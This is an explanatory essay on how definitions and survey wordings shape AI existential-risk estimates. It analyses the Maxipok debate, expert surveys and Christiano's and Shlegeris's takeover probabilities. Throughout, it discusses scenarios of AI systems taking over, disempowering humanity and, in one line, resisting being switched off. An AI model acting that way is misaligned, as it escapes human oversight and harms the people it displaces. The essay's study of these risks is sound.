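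In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that following maxipok can do harm. They imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk but lock in a more authoritarian and less diverse society, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government despite this loss.

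They separate the two effects with a formula. The change in expected value that an action brings about is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript x means we take the action, and b means we do not. The formula sets the value of a catastrophe at 0. The part before the plus sign is the benefit from lowering existential risk, and the part after it is the benefit from improving the futures in which we avoid catastrophe.

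If an OK future without the world government is worth 100, the government changes expected value by (1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. The government makes things worse overall, but under Maxipok, only the gain of 1 counts.

The rule would still be a good guide if nearly every future were either close to worthless or close to the best, because there would be little to gain from improving an OK future. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people who expect superintelligence often hold a similar belief, that everything depends on whether we align AI.

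One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization will keep improving until it is close to the best. Very rich people eventually run out of things to buy for themselves, so they might spend the rest of a cosmic fortune on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the rich might instead spend it on endless temples to their favourite god. An immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or refuse to hear moral arguments in case they were persuasive.

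Dichotomy might also be true if value had a low upper limit that most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. But suffering does not seem to have a similar limit, since ten times as many victims would plausibly be ten times as bad. Futures would then range from excellent to extremely bad, and we would have no reason to expect them to cluster at two points.

A different argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, so a civilization that doesn't devote itself to that use would achieve comparatively little. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly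 than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided on this point.

Their most persuasive objection to Dichotomy is that different groups may divide up the universe. If people devoted to the best use of resources control 30% of the stars, the future could be worth about 30% of the best, even if everyone else achieves almost nothing. The objection works well if there are a few large groups. With millions of small ones, the good and bad territories might average out, so that most surviving futures would have a similar value. The main thing we could affect would then be whether humanity survives.

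Maxipok could also be right if nothing short of an existential catastrophe has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi answer by pointing to the lock-in mechanisms above. They add that if only extinction had lasting effects, the sensible goal would be to keep some civilization of human origin going. An AI takeover would not threaten that goal, because the AI's civilization would be of human origin.

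They would replace Maxipok's single target with a wider class of "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. That threshold is far lower than any in Dina's table.

### How much of the dispute is about the definition

Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the two people who proposed the expected-value definition, replied under the forum version of the paper (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He points out that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so we should judge it by how often following it leads to good choices, and a few failures do not refute it. He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible, in which most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best outcomes are themselves existential catastrophes, because they leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had.

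If he is right, Maxipok already implies that we should prevent most bad lock-ins. But *Against Maxipok*, a summary by Forethought, the research group that published the paper, describes an existential catastrophe as something that makes the future "roughly as bad as human extinction". This sounds like a stricter test, and a future that kept 8% of its value might not meet it.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a lock-in that leaves the future worth 8, and that otherwise the future is worth 100. A treaty that made the lock-in impossible would raise the expected value from 81.6 to 100. Under Cotton-Barratt's 10% line, the lock-in is an existential catastrophe, so the whole gain of 18.4 comes from lower existential risk, whereas under the stricter test it comes from improving a future without existential catastrophe. Supporters of either definition should want the treaty, but without it their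 estimates of existential risk would differ by 20 percentage points.

The bioweapons example remains a counterexample to Maxipok even if the definition changes, because the world government leaves 95% of the future's value and no plausible threshold would make that an existential catastrophe. How much this matters depends on how many real lock-ins would remove a moderate share of the future's value rather than nearly all of it, and neither side has a good way to count them. Cotton-Barratt says "most" rather than all, and accepts that a universe divided equally between a civilization that uses it well and one that does not would be an exception.

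### Whether a wonderful future can be a catastrophe

If the best possible future is good enough, even a wonderful future can fall below the threshold. William Kiely objected to this in a comment on Dickens's essay. Kiely assigned 10⁹ units of value to a year in the lives of the billion happiest people of 2020, and called a future astronomically good if it was worth more than 10³⁰ units. Many such futures would be worth less than 1% of the best possible one, but it felt wrong to Kiely to say that an existential catastrophe had occurred in any of them.

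Michael St Jules replied that this feeling is probably a reason to doubt the form of total utilitarianism that produces the result. The gap between extinction and a wonderful future might be tiny compared with the gap between that future and the best one. If the term "existential catastrophe" is meant to convey how much is at stake, it should cover the second gap too.

Kiely has the better argument about language, because most people who hear "catastrophe" will imagine ruins. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a participant warns against assuming that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best would be barren. Its joy, freedom and discoveries would be real, and could far exceed everything good that has happened so far. St Jules's point about the stakes still holds, but people can make it by calling such a future disappointing, as Dickens does.

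Another commenter, Linch, reasoned that someone with one precise idea of flourishing would probably find that most rival ideas, even carried out perfectly, achieved far less than 1% of the possible value. If a future has to reach 1% of the best by that person's standards, existential risk could be over 99% even if we solve AI alignment. Linch suspected that the argument was missing a step. St Jules suggested dividing the universe between the competing ideas. With ten of them, each would achieve at least about a tenth of what it could have achieved alone, provided that their supporters did not fight or undo one another's work.

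### The same future under different moral views

Whether a limited future is a loss at all depends on population ethics. Suppose people live comfortably on Earth until it becomes uninhabitable, and never leave. This future contains 100 units of happiness and 15 of suffering, much of it among wild animals. The alternative is a civilization that fills the galaxy, with 10,000 units of happiness and 2,000 of suffering. These invented numbers understate the possible difference in size. Dickens suggests that such a civilization could contain a trillion times as many happy lives as exist today.

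| Moral view | Staying on Earth | Filling the galaxy | Is staying on Earth a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 100 − 15 = 85 | 10,000 − 2,000 = 8,000 | Yes, because it loses about 99% of the value |
| Person-affecting view | No worse for anyone now alive | No better for anyone now alive | No |
| Suffering counts ten times as much as happiness | 100 − 150 = −50 | 10,000 − 20,000 = −10,000 | No, because filling the galaxy would be far worse |

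The person-affecting row assumes that people now alive would do equally well either way, and it leaves out the wild animals. Dickens points out that people who see no need to create happy lives usually think it is bad to create miserable ones. For them, continued animal suffering could matter even more than it does on the total view, because creating happy humans cannot make up for it.

Whether filling the galaxy is better than staying on Earth can depend on how much extra weight a person gives to suffering. MacAskill estimates in draft work that suffering should count for roughly four to ten times as much as happiness. If it counts for four times as much, staying on Earth is worth 40 and filling the galaxy is worth 2,000, so staying on Earth loses 98% of the value. At ten times, both futures are worse than extinction, and filling the galaxy is 200 times as bad as staying on Earth.

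Forecasts about space can go wrong for the same reason. Brian Tomasik, who prioritizes reducing suffering, once asked people whether colonizing space would cause "net suffering". Pablo Stafforini gave a 1% chance that it would produce more suffering than happiness, and a 99% chance that it would increase total suffering. Stafforini has since withdrawn both figures, but they were consistent with each other, because colonizing a galaxy could greatly increase suffering while increasing happiness even more.

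These moral views can also disagree even if humanity would never have left Earth. Greaves describes extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the planet can support, without hastening human extinction. If the population fell by 95% and later generations lived as well as people did before, the future would lose about 95% of its value on the total view, but on a person-affecting view the smaller size of those generations would not count as a loss.

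## What surveys and forecasting studies have asked

Survey respondents rarely get to choose a threshold or a baseline. They read a one-sentence question, decide what it covers and give a probability. Anyone using that probability needs to know the question's wording, because it sets which outcomes count, by when, from what causes and on what assumptions.

### Four wordings for the same researchers

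Journalists often report that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction. The figure comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of the people contacted, had all published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version in 2025.

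Half of the respondents estimated the chance that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter estimated the chance that it would do so within 100 years. The remaining quarter estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause that outcome.

Nearly everyone also answered a question in which they were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

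| What respondents estimated | Number who answered | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| The long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming machines outperform people at everything | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

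The phrase about disempowerment covers much more than extinction. An AI takeover that left people alive under a cruel and permanent regime would count. Respondents have to decide for themselves whether a comfortable life without control is as severe as extinction and therefore counts. Ana, who gives extinction 5% and comfortable disempowerment 20%, could honestly answer either 5% or 25%. A future in which people keep control but lock in mediocre values does not count, however much value is lost.

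The general wording also covers any way AI could lead to disaster, including terrorists using an obedient AI to design a virus. The wording about human inability to control AI excludes that case, and any extinction it does cover would also count as caused by AI advances. The narrower event therefore cannot be more likely than the broader one, but its median estimate was 10%, twice the median for the general wording.

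Different people answered each question, so no individual respondent made a mistake. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the groups should have held similar views. The difference of 3.2 percentage points between their means is probably not luck, since with groups of this size and answers this spread out, chance alone would produce a gap that large in less than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 edition of the survey, with about 150 people in each group, also found medians of 5% and 10%.

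A likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to picture. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer event that includes it, a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy. The phrase about controlling "future advanced AI systems" may also have led some people to assume that such systems would exist, and so to give a conditional probability, which is usually higher. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

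### From the question to the headline

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed the survey in January 2024, which all reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. They left out disempowerment, an omission that Grace and colleagues had made easy by presenting the results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?"

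A respondent who answered 5% might have meant a 4% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment, or the reverse. AI Impacts did not ask for the split, so the median probability of extinction alone is unknown and could be well below 5%.

Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. One of his complaints was that some questions required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything. That complaint is fair for the question on long-run impact, but the three wordings about extinction or disempowerment don't include this assumption.

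Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and regretted it, complained that it did not specify how or when extinction would happen, or what the AI could do. More detail would make the answers easier to interpret. It might also raise the estimates, if naming a cause leads people to imagine it more vividly.

### Asking about lost value

Bensinger's May 2021 survey used an openly evaluative question. He sent it to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. They estimated the probability that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%. When the question gave too little technical safety research as the cause, the median was 20% and the mean about 30%.

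This wording has no time limit and does not mention extinction. It counts a comfortable future on one planet if we never left because an AI disobeyed. But it excludes a future that people waste by their own choices, such as the one under the unamendable constitution of 2080, because the AI systems in that future do exactly what their owners want.

Respondents disagreed about what "drastically less" meant. One was unsure whether it covered only a destroyed world or also a wonderful future that could have been far better, and chose a number in between. Another answered 50% but thought 15% was closer on the most plausible narrow reading. Both figures were based on the same expectations, so the more than threefold difference came from interpretation alone.

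Bensinger had left the threshold vague because he thought most AI catastrophes would destroy at least 98% of the future's value, so the exact line would not matter much. In the discussion afterwards, he said losing 10% of the galaxies we could reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe. Some readers had taken "drastically" to mean losing most of the value. Someone who thinks a moderately bad future is likely would give very different answers under those two readings.

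The results also depended on who responded. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI. Respondents from MIRI gave a mean of 80% to the question about disobedient AI, compared with about 21% for those from OpenAI.

These influences are also hard to separate in another survey from around the same time, which drew 75 responses from an overlapping set of organizations and used Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. The median estimate was 10% for a catastrophe due to AI at any time, even though the question also covered misuse, which Bensinger's did not. Only about 2% of respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with 19% in Bensinger's survey. Respondents also chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low numbers seem more normal. Any of these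 differences could have lowered the median.

The same people gave a median probability of 5% for a catastrophe within 50 years, half their median for a catastrophe at any time. That comparison is more informative because the respondents and the definition stayed the same.

### Outcomes that a historian could check

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has mostly avoided evaluative wording. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and economic changes a few months or years ahead.

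The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 humans surviving, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and their median for an AI-caused catastrophe by then was 2.13%. The forecasters, date and cause were the same in both questions, so the nearly sixfold difference comes from how the outcome was defined. The AI experts' median for extinction was 3%, higher than the superforecasters' median for the much broader category of catastrophe.

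Neither question covered disempowerment, so a forecaster who had given extinction and catastrophe a probability of zero would have been exactly right even if AI took over in 2060 and kept eight billion people in comfort.

The tournament did little to bring the two sides together, so FRI ran a smaller follow-up study in April and May 2023 to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. All of the worried participants were experts in a relevant field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

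Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", with one of two conditions lasting continuously for at least a million years:

- The world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars. That is about a hundredth of what it produced in 2022.
- The human population stays below 1 million.

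Either condition had to begin before 2100. By the end of the project, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The participants shared a definition with numerical limits and had weeks to discuss it, so this gap comes from different predictions rather than different definitions. For example, they disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction and how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group put more weight on cases where a more intelligent species had driven others extinct, as humans did to many large mammals.

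One reader of the study estimated that its precise definition covered only about a quarter of the probability he gave to existential catastrophe from AI takeover. He thought AI systems would probably make the economy grow enormously and keep some humans alive, so neither limit would be met. Someone who shared this view and put the chance of such a catastrophe at 40% would answer FRI's question with 10%.

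FRI's researchers replied that they had wanted something closer to Ord's definition. After several interviews with experts, they could not find satisfactory tests for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's potential. The worried experts who advised them thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger.

Participants in the study also gave the year in which they expected AI to have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues note that participants might not all see displacement as bad. It could include people choosing to follow the advice of a trustworthy AI, so these dates cannot be treated as forecasts of when doom would occur.

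### Why the two groups seemed to converge

The groups' answers were much closer on a question about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years. These harms included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average self-reported well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table also shows their answers to a question about mass death.

| Outcome | Horizon | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
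|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years | By 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Any of the wider set of harms from AI | Next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The groups' forecasts converged when more kinds of disaster counted as doom, but the time horizon changed too. We therefore can't attribute the convergence to the broader definition alone, or conclude from it that the groups had mainly disagreed about what counts as doom.

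The sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned group concentrated theirs before 2100. If the sceptics' 30% were spread perfectly evenly, the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 would contain about 2.3% (30% × 77/1,000). That is about 19 times their forecast for extinction or collapse, so the wider outcomes probably mattered. It is also only a thirteenth of the 30%, so the longer horizon probably mattered a great deal too. This calculation is rough because nobody's forecast was perfectly even.

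The question about mass death counted more outcomes than the one about extinction or collapse, but kept the horizon at 2100. The sceptics' median rose about eightfold and the ratio between the groups' forecasts shrank, but the difference between them grew from about 20 percentage points to 31.

To properly separate the effect of the wider definition from that of the longer time horizon, the same participants would have to estimate the probability of the wider harms by 2100 and of the narrow catastrophe over 1,000 years. If the sceptics still gave close to 0.12% for the wider harms by 2100, the longer horizon would explain nearly all of the convergence.

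FRI also corrected how it reported one of its questions in November 2025, after a reader pointed out a problem. For a later panel on AI progress, it had experts predict what percentage of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average answer was 23%, which FRI first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different, because an expert who was certain that progress would be slow could still predict that 23% of the panel would call it rapid.

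### Asking what worries people most

Some social scientists think researchers should not be asked for these probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI Impacts question treats AI researchers as if they had special access to the future. They also say that it reveals little about how varied or uncertain researchers' views are, and that it doesn't let respondents describe the risks in their own way.

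Their team at University College London (UCL) instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited nearly 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Of those respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer to this question. The researchers read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each answer.

Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk received 3.4%, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize as only 3% of researchers prioritizing existential risks.

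That figure depends on how the team divided up the answers. The team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) as separate categories. Their example of disempowerment is a fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable, an outcome that would count as doom under several of the definitions discussed earlier. Combining all three categories would give between 4.0% and 8.4%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

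The 3% also measures something different from p(doom). A researcher could put the chance of extinction this century at 10% and still write "misinformation", because it is already happening or because they work on it. Another might think extinction very unlikely but worry about it most because it would be so terrible. The result is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first when they answer in their own words, but it does not show that few think it likely.

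The criticism of the AI Impacts survey is only partly fair. The survey did ask about other dangers, and 86% of the respondents who rated the spread of false information said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents also disagreed widely, with estimates of extinction or disempowerment ranging from 0% to 100%. But the median alone doesn't show that disagreement, and respondents to UCL's open question raised worries that AI Impacts had not listed.

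Both samples could be unrepresentative. UCL reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts UCL's rate at 4%, which matches the share of invited people whose answers the UCL team analysed. AI Impacts' own survey had a response rate of 15%.

### The same words in new surveys

The AI Impacts question has become a standard one for other researchers to use. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the organizers asked a version of it. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The 2023 AI Impacts respondents had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

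Much of this difference probably comes from who attended, since people who choose to spend an evening on the dangers of AI are likely to be worried already. But the organizers also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and had people choose from ranges instead of writing a number. Someone who reads "unimpeded" as "if nobody does anything to prevent it" will estimate the danger without new laws or safety work, which could be much higher than the danger with them. AI also advanced a long way in the two years between the surveys. The two medians are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

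In November 2026, Kauk put the question to 241 language models, asking each one five times at every reasoning setting it offered (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 human researchers.

Kauk copied the human question word for word, but the same message also asked the models to choose the most likely cause of the outcome from four options, each with a description. In 88% of their answers, the models chose the difficulty of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than humans. The human researchers who answered the general question had not seen that list. Other researchers, whose question named loss of control, gave a median of 10%, the same as the models. The match could be a coincidence, but copying the wording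 did not ensure that the models and the researchers were asked the same thing.

The models' agreement is also weak evidence about the risk itself, because the models learned from much of the same writing, probably including reports of the AI Impacts survey. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk says the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

### How much the wording matters

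AI Impacts asked about the risk using four wordings. Three had a median answer of 5% and one had a median of 10%, so AI Impacts argues that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% chance of "extinction or similar", whichever wording was used. People who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, which suggests that the figure doesn't come from worried researchers being keener to take part.

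This is good evidence for the claim as AI Impacts states it, but much weaker evidence that definitions make little difference. The four wordings differed in time horizon, cause, assumption and answer format, but hardly in the outcome they described. All four grouped extinction with other disasters, so nobody answered a question about extinction alone, or about a comfortable future without human control.

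The median can also stay at 5% despite large changes in the answers, because people tend to choose round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%. The means varied much more. The mean was about 16.6% across the three wordings about extinction or disempowerment, but 9.0% when nearly the same people answered the question about long-run impact.

That is the opposite of what the definitions would suggest. The answers should have been higher because "extremely bad" should include extinction and any equally severe disempowerment, and because respondents were told to assume that very powerful machines would exist. The format probably lowered the answers, since dividing 100% among five kinds of outcome forces people to leave room for the good ones.

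Other parts of the survey show that seemingly minor changes in wording can greatly change researchers' answers. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. When it asked about every *occupation*, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

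Members of the public can be even more sensitive to how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. The median was 5% under one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million under another, which gave examples of very unlikely events with their odds. Both versions asked about the same risk. An answer of 5% from someone who rarely uses probabilities may mean little more than "unlikely, but possible".

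Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' training may protect them from such an extreme effect. They also point out that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so further reflection might not lower them.

Wording is only one reason people report different numbers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. An expert who has never heard the argument that an AI might resist being switched off could give a lower figure than a colleague who has, even if both have the same outcomes in mind.

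An experiment on definitions would have to vary only the outcome being asked about, keeping the deadline, causes, assumptions, examples and answer format the same. Researchers could randomly divide one population into three groups and ask one about extinction, another about extinction or any permanent loss of control, and the third about the loss of most of the future's value. None of the studies above did this. FRI's tournament came closest, with separate questions about extinction and mass death, but it did not test definitions based on disempowerment or lost value.

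The groups would need to be fairly large because people's answers vary widely. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points for the general AI Impacts question. At that level, researchers would need about 330 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between means, and about 920 to detect a 3-point difference. The AI Impacts survey had enough respondents for either test.

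Even if the groups' answers differed greatly, respondents might not have applied the definitions as written. As with the disempowerment question at the 2026 Summit, some might leave out futures they did not mind. The experimenters could check by asking each person which of several described futures they had counted. They could also ask some people all three questions, since anyone who gives extinction a higher probability than "extinction or any permanent loss of control" has misread a question or made a mistake.

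## Comparing two published figures

Survey respondents at least read the same question. Most published p(doom) figures come from interviews, lectures and social media posts, where each speaker decides what the number is for. A reader can still compare two of them in five steps:

1. For each figure, write down the outcome, the time horizon, the causes it covers and any condition attached to it. Put a question mark where the speaker did not say.
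2. Split the outcomes into parts that do not overlap, so that each figure is the sum of one or more parts.
3. Fill in the probabilities each person has given, and any others that follow by adding or subtracting.
4. For each part still missing, work out the lowest and highest values that fit what the person did say.
5. Compare single parts, or totals built from the same parts.

Published figures can be attributed to the wrong person, so it helps to check who gave each one before comparing them. In November 2026 Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, wrote that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that AI misalignment would stop people from living normally within a year, because they were "dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage such as a major war. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*, attributed the remark to Shlegeris. Four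 days later Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, cited Dellinger's article but attributed the same words to Paul Christiano. Anyone relying on Wilkins's article would mistake Shlegeris's estimate for Christiano's when comparing it with another.

### Christiano's figures from 2023

In April 2023 Christiano told the Bankless podcast that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans died. He also spoke of "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level. Some people misinterpreted these numbers, so on 27 April he published a longer set of estimates, but the press kept using the podcast figures. On 3 May *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) led with the lower figure, while The Independent reported the 50-50 one.

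*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces the longer set, along with diagrams that readers drew to work out how the numbers overlapped. The main figures were:

- **AI takeover: 22%.** This included a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, and a 7% chance of a later takeover by smarter systems that those AIs had built.
- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%.** Takeover accounted for 11% and other causes, such as a more destructive war, for 9%.
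- **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%.**

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. The ten years start when somebody builds it, so the figures are not tied to a calendar date.

Adding the three figures would give 88%, but this counts some futures two or three times. Christiano gave takeover a 22% chance, including an 11% chance of a takeover in which most people die, which leaves 11% for takeovers that most people survive. (He thought almost all the takeover risk fell within the same ten years, so the subtraction is approximately right.) Futures in which most people die without a takeover account for another 9%. Subtracting 22% and 9% from 46% leaves 15% for other irreversible failures. His examples were a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments and "driving ourselves crazy". The remaining 54% covers all other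 futures.

The columns of the table apply five inclusion rules to the same expectations.

| Part | Probability | Takeover that kills most people | Most people die | Any takeover | Any takeover, or most people die | Any irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% | doom | doom | doom | doom | doom |
| AI takes over and most people live | 11% | not doom | not doom | doom | doom | doom |
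| Most people die without a takeover | 9% | not doom | doom | not doom | doom | doom |
| Some other irreversible failure | 15% | not doom | not doom | not doom | not doom | doom |
| None of these | 54% | not doom | not doom | not doom | not doom | not doom |
| **p(doom)** | | **11%** | **20%** | **22%** | **31%** | **46%** |

A person who shared all of Christiano's expectations could therefore report anything from 11% to 46%. Both podcast figures are consistent with the table. The 10% to 20% was for takeovers that kill many or most people, and the 50-50 is close to the total for every irreversible failure. Someone who read both Bove's article and The Independent's might have thought that Christiano had contradicted himself.

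Splitting the figures also corrected one reader's mistaken comparison. The reader put the chance of an existential catastrophe during a period of explosive technological growth at 80% to 90%, and had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. After seeing the 46%, the reader decided that their estimates were not so far apart.

The table has no column for extinction alone, because Christiano did not estimate it. By "most humans" he meant more than half. He later said he had treated most people dying and everyone dying as about equally likely when there is no takeover, but was not sure of this. Under that assumption, his probability of extinction was between 9% and 20%. Otherwise it could have been from 0% to 20%.

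The table might also need another row for someone who welcomes some AI successors. Christiano defined takeover as a world governed by AI systems that do not share our values or care much about helping us. He thought this would be pretty bad on average, but not necessarily an objectively terrible future.

He warned that all these numbers were best guesses with "0.5 significant figures", and said he might give 50% one day and 66% or 33% the next. Only the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that. So the difference between his 11% and his 9% means very little. If one person's answer can double from one day to the next, another person's figure is good evidence that they disagree only if it differs by more than a factor of two.

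### His warning in 2026

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and nobody can stop them. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards. He added that even if we survived, a takeover would end human self-determination.

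The high risk was therefore of takeover, and he gave no probability of extinction. But the subtitle of Wells's article says that AI "will probably kill most of us".

That subtitle may be partly based on another line from the lecture, which Gibbs (2026) used in the headline *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Christiano said that for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. Someone could accept this and still expect to die of something else, because the most likely cause of death can still be unlikely. Heart disease is the leading cause in the United States and accounts for only about a fifth of deaths. If an AI accident has probability *q* of killing someone, and heart disease causes a fifth of the remaining deaths, AI becomes the leading cause once *q* is greater than 0.2 × (1 − *q*), which happens at about 17%.

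Is he more worried than he was in 2023? The table sets out what he has said about takeover or loss of control.

| Date | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | Almost all within ten years of powerful AI | None; he assumed realistic efforts to prevent it | 22% |
| April 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans build | Not stated | No effort to avoid takeover | About 50% |
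| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of human control | One year | None | 4% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of human control | Three years | None | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | Developers build as fast as they can | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

Dellinger reports the September figures, which Christiano called subjective judgments. Christiano gave the last figure in an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He gave it as a private citizen (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), so it is not an estimate by OpenAI's board.

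The two figures of about 50% don't show that his view stayed the same over three and a half years. The earlier one had no deadline, and its condition was different, since developers can hurry and still make some effort to avoid a takeover. Comparing the 22% with the 10% would be more misleading. The 22% covered a takeover whenever powerful AI arrived, while the 10% covered a single year, so the lower figure doesn't show that he had become less worried.

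A change of view about timing could explain all of this. Someone who had always put the total risk at 22% could assign nearly half of it to the next year after coming to expect powerful AI very soon. Christiano's own account supports this explanation. He told Patel that what had been a hypothetical future risk was now a severe risk over the next 6 to 12 months, and that there was maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. The figures don't show whether he also thinks powerful AI is more likely to take over once it exists.

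### Shlegeris on takeover and extinction

A reader of the 2026 Summit results asked Shlegeris for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. He replied that AI takeover in that time was "like 35%", and that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt gives extinction a 25% chance if AI takes over, so we can multiply:

0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or roughly 9%.

This does not quite answer the reader's question, because the time horizons differ. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts extinction within 300 years of the takeover, so the 9% is the chance that AI takes over in the next ten years and that humans die out because of it within those 300 years. The chance of extinction within ten years could be much lower. The 9% also leaves out extinction from later takeovers and from other causes, though Shlegeris said takeover was the main reason he expected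 massive numbers of deaths in the next decade.

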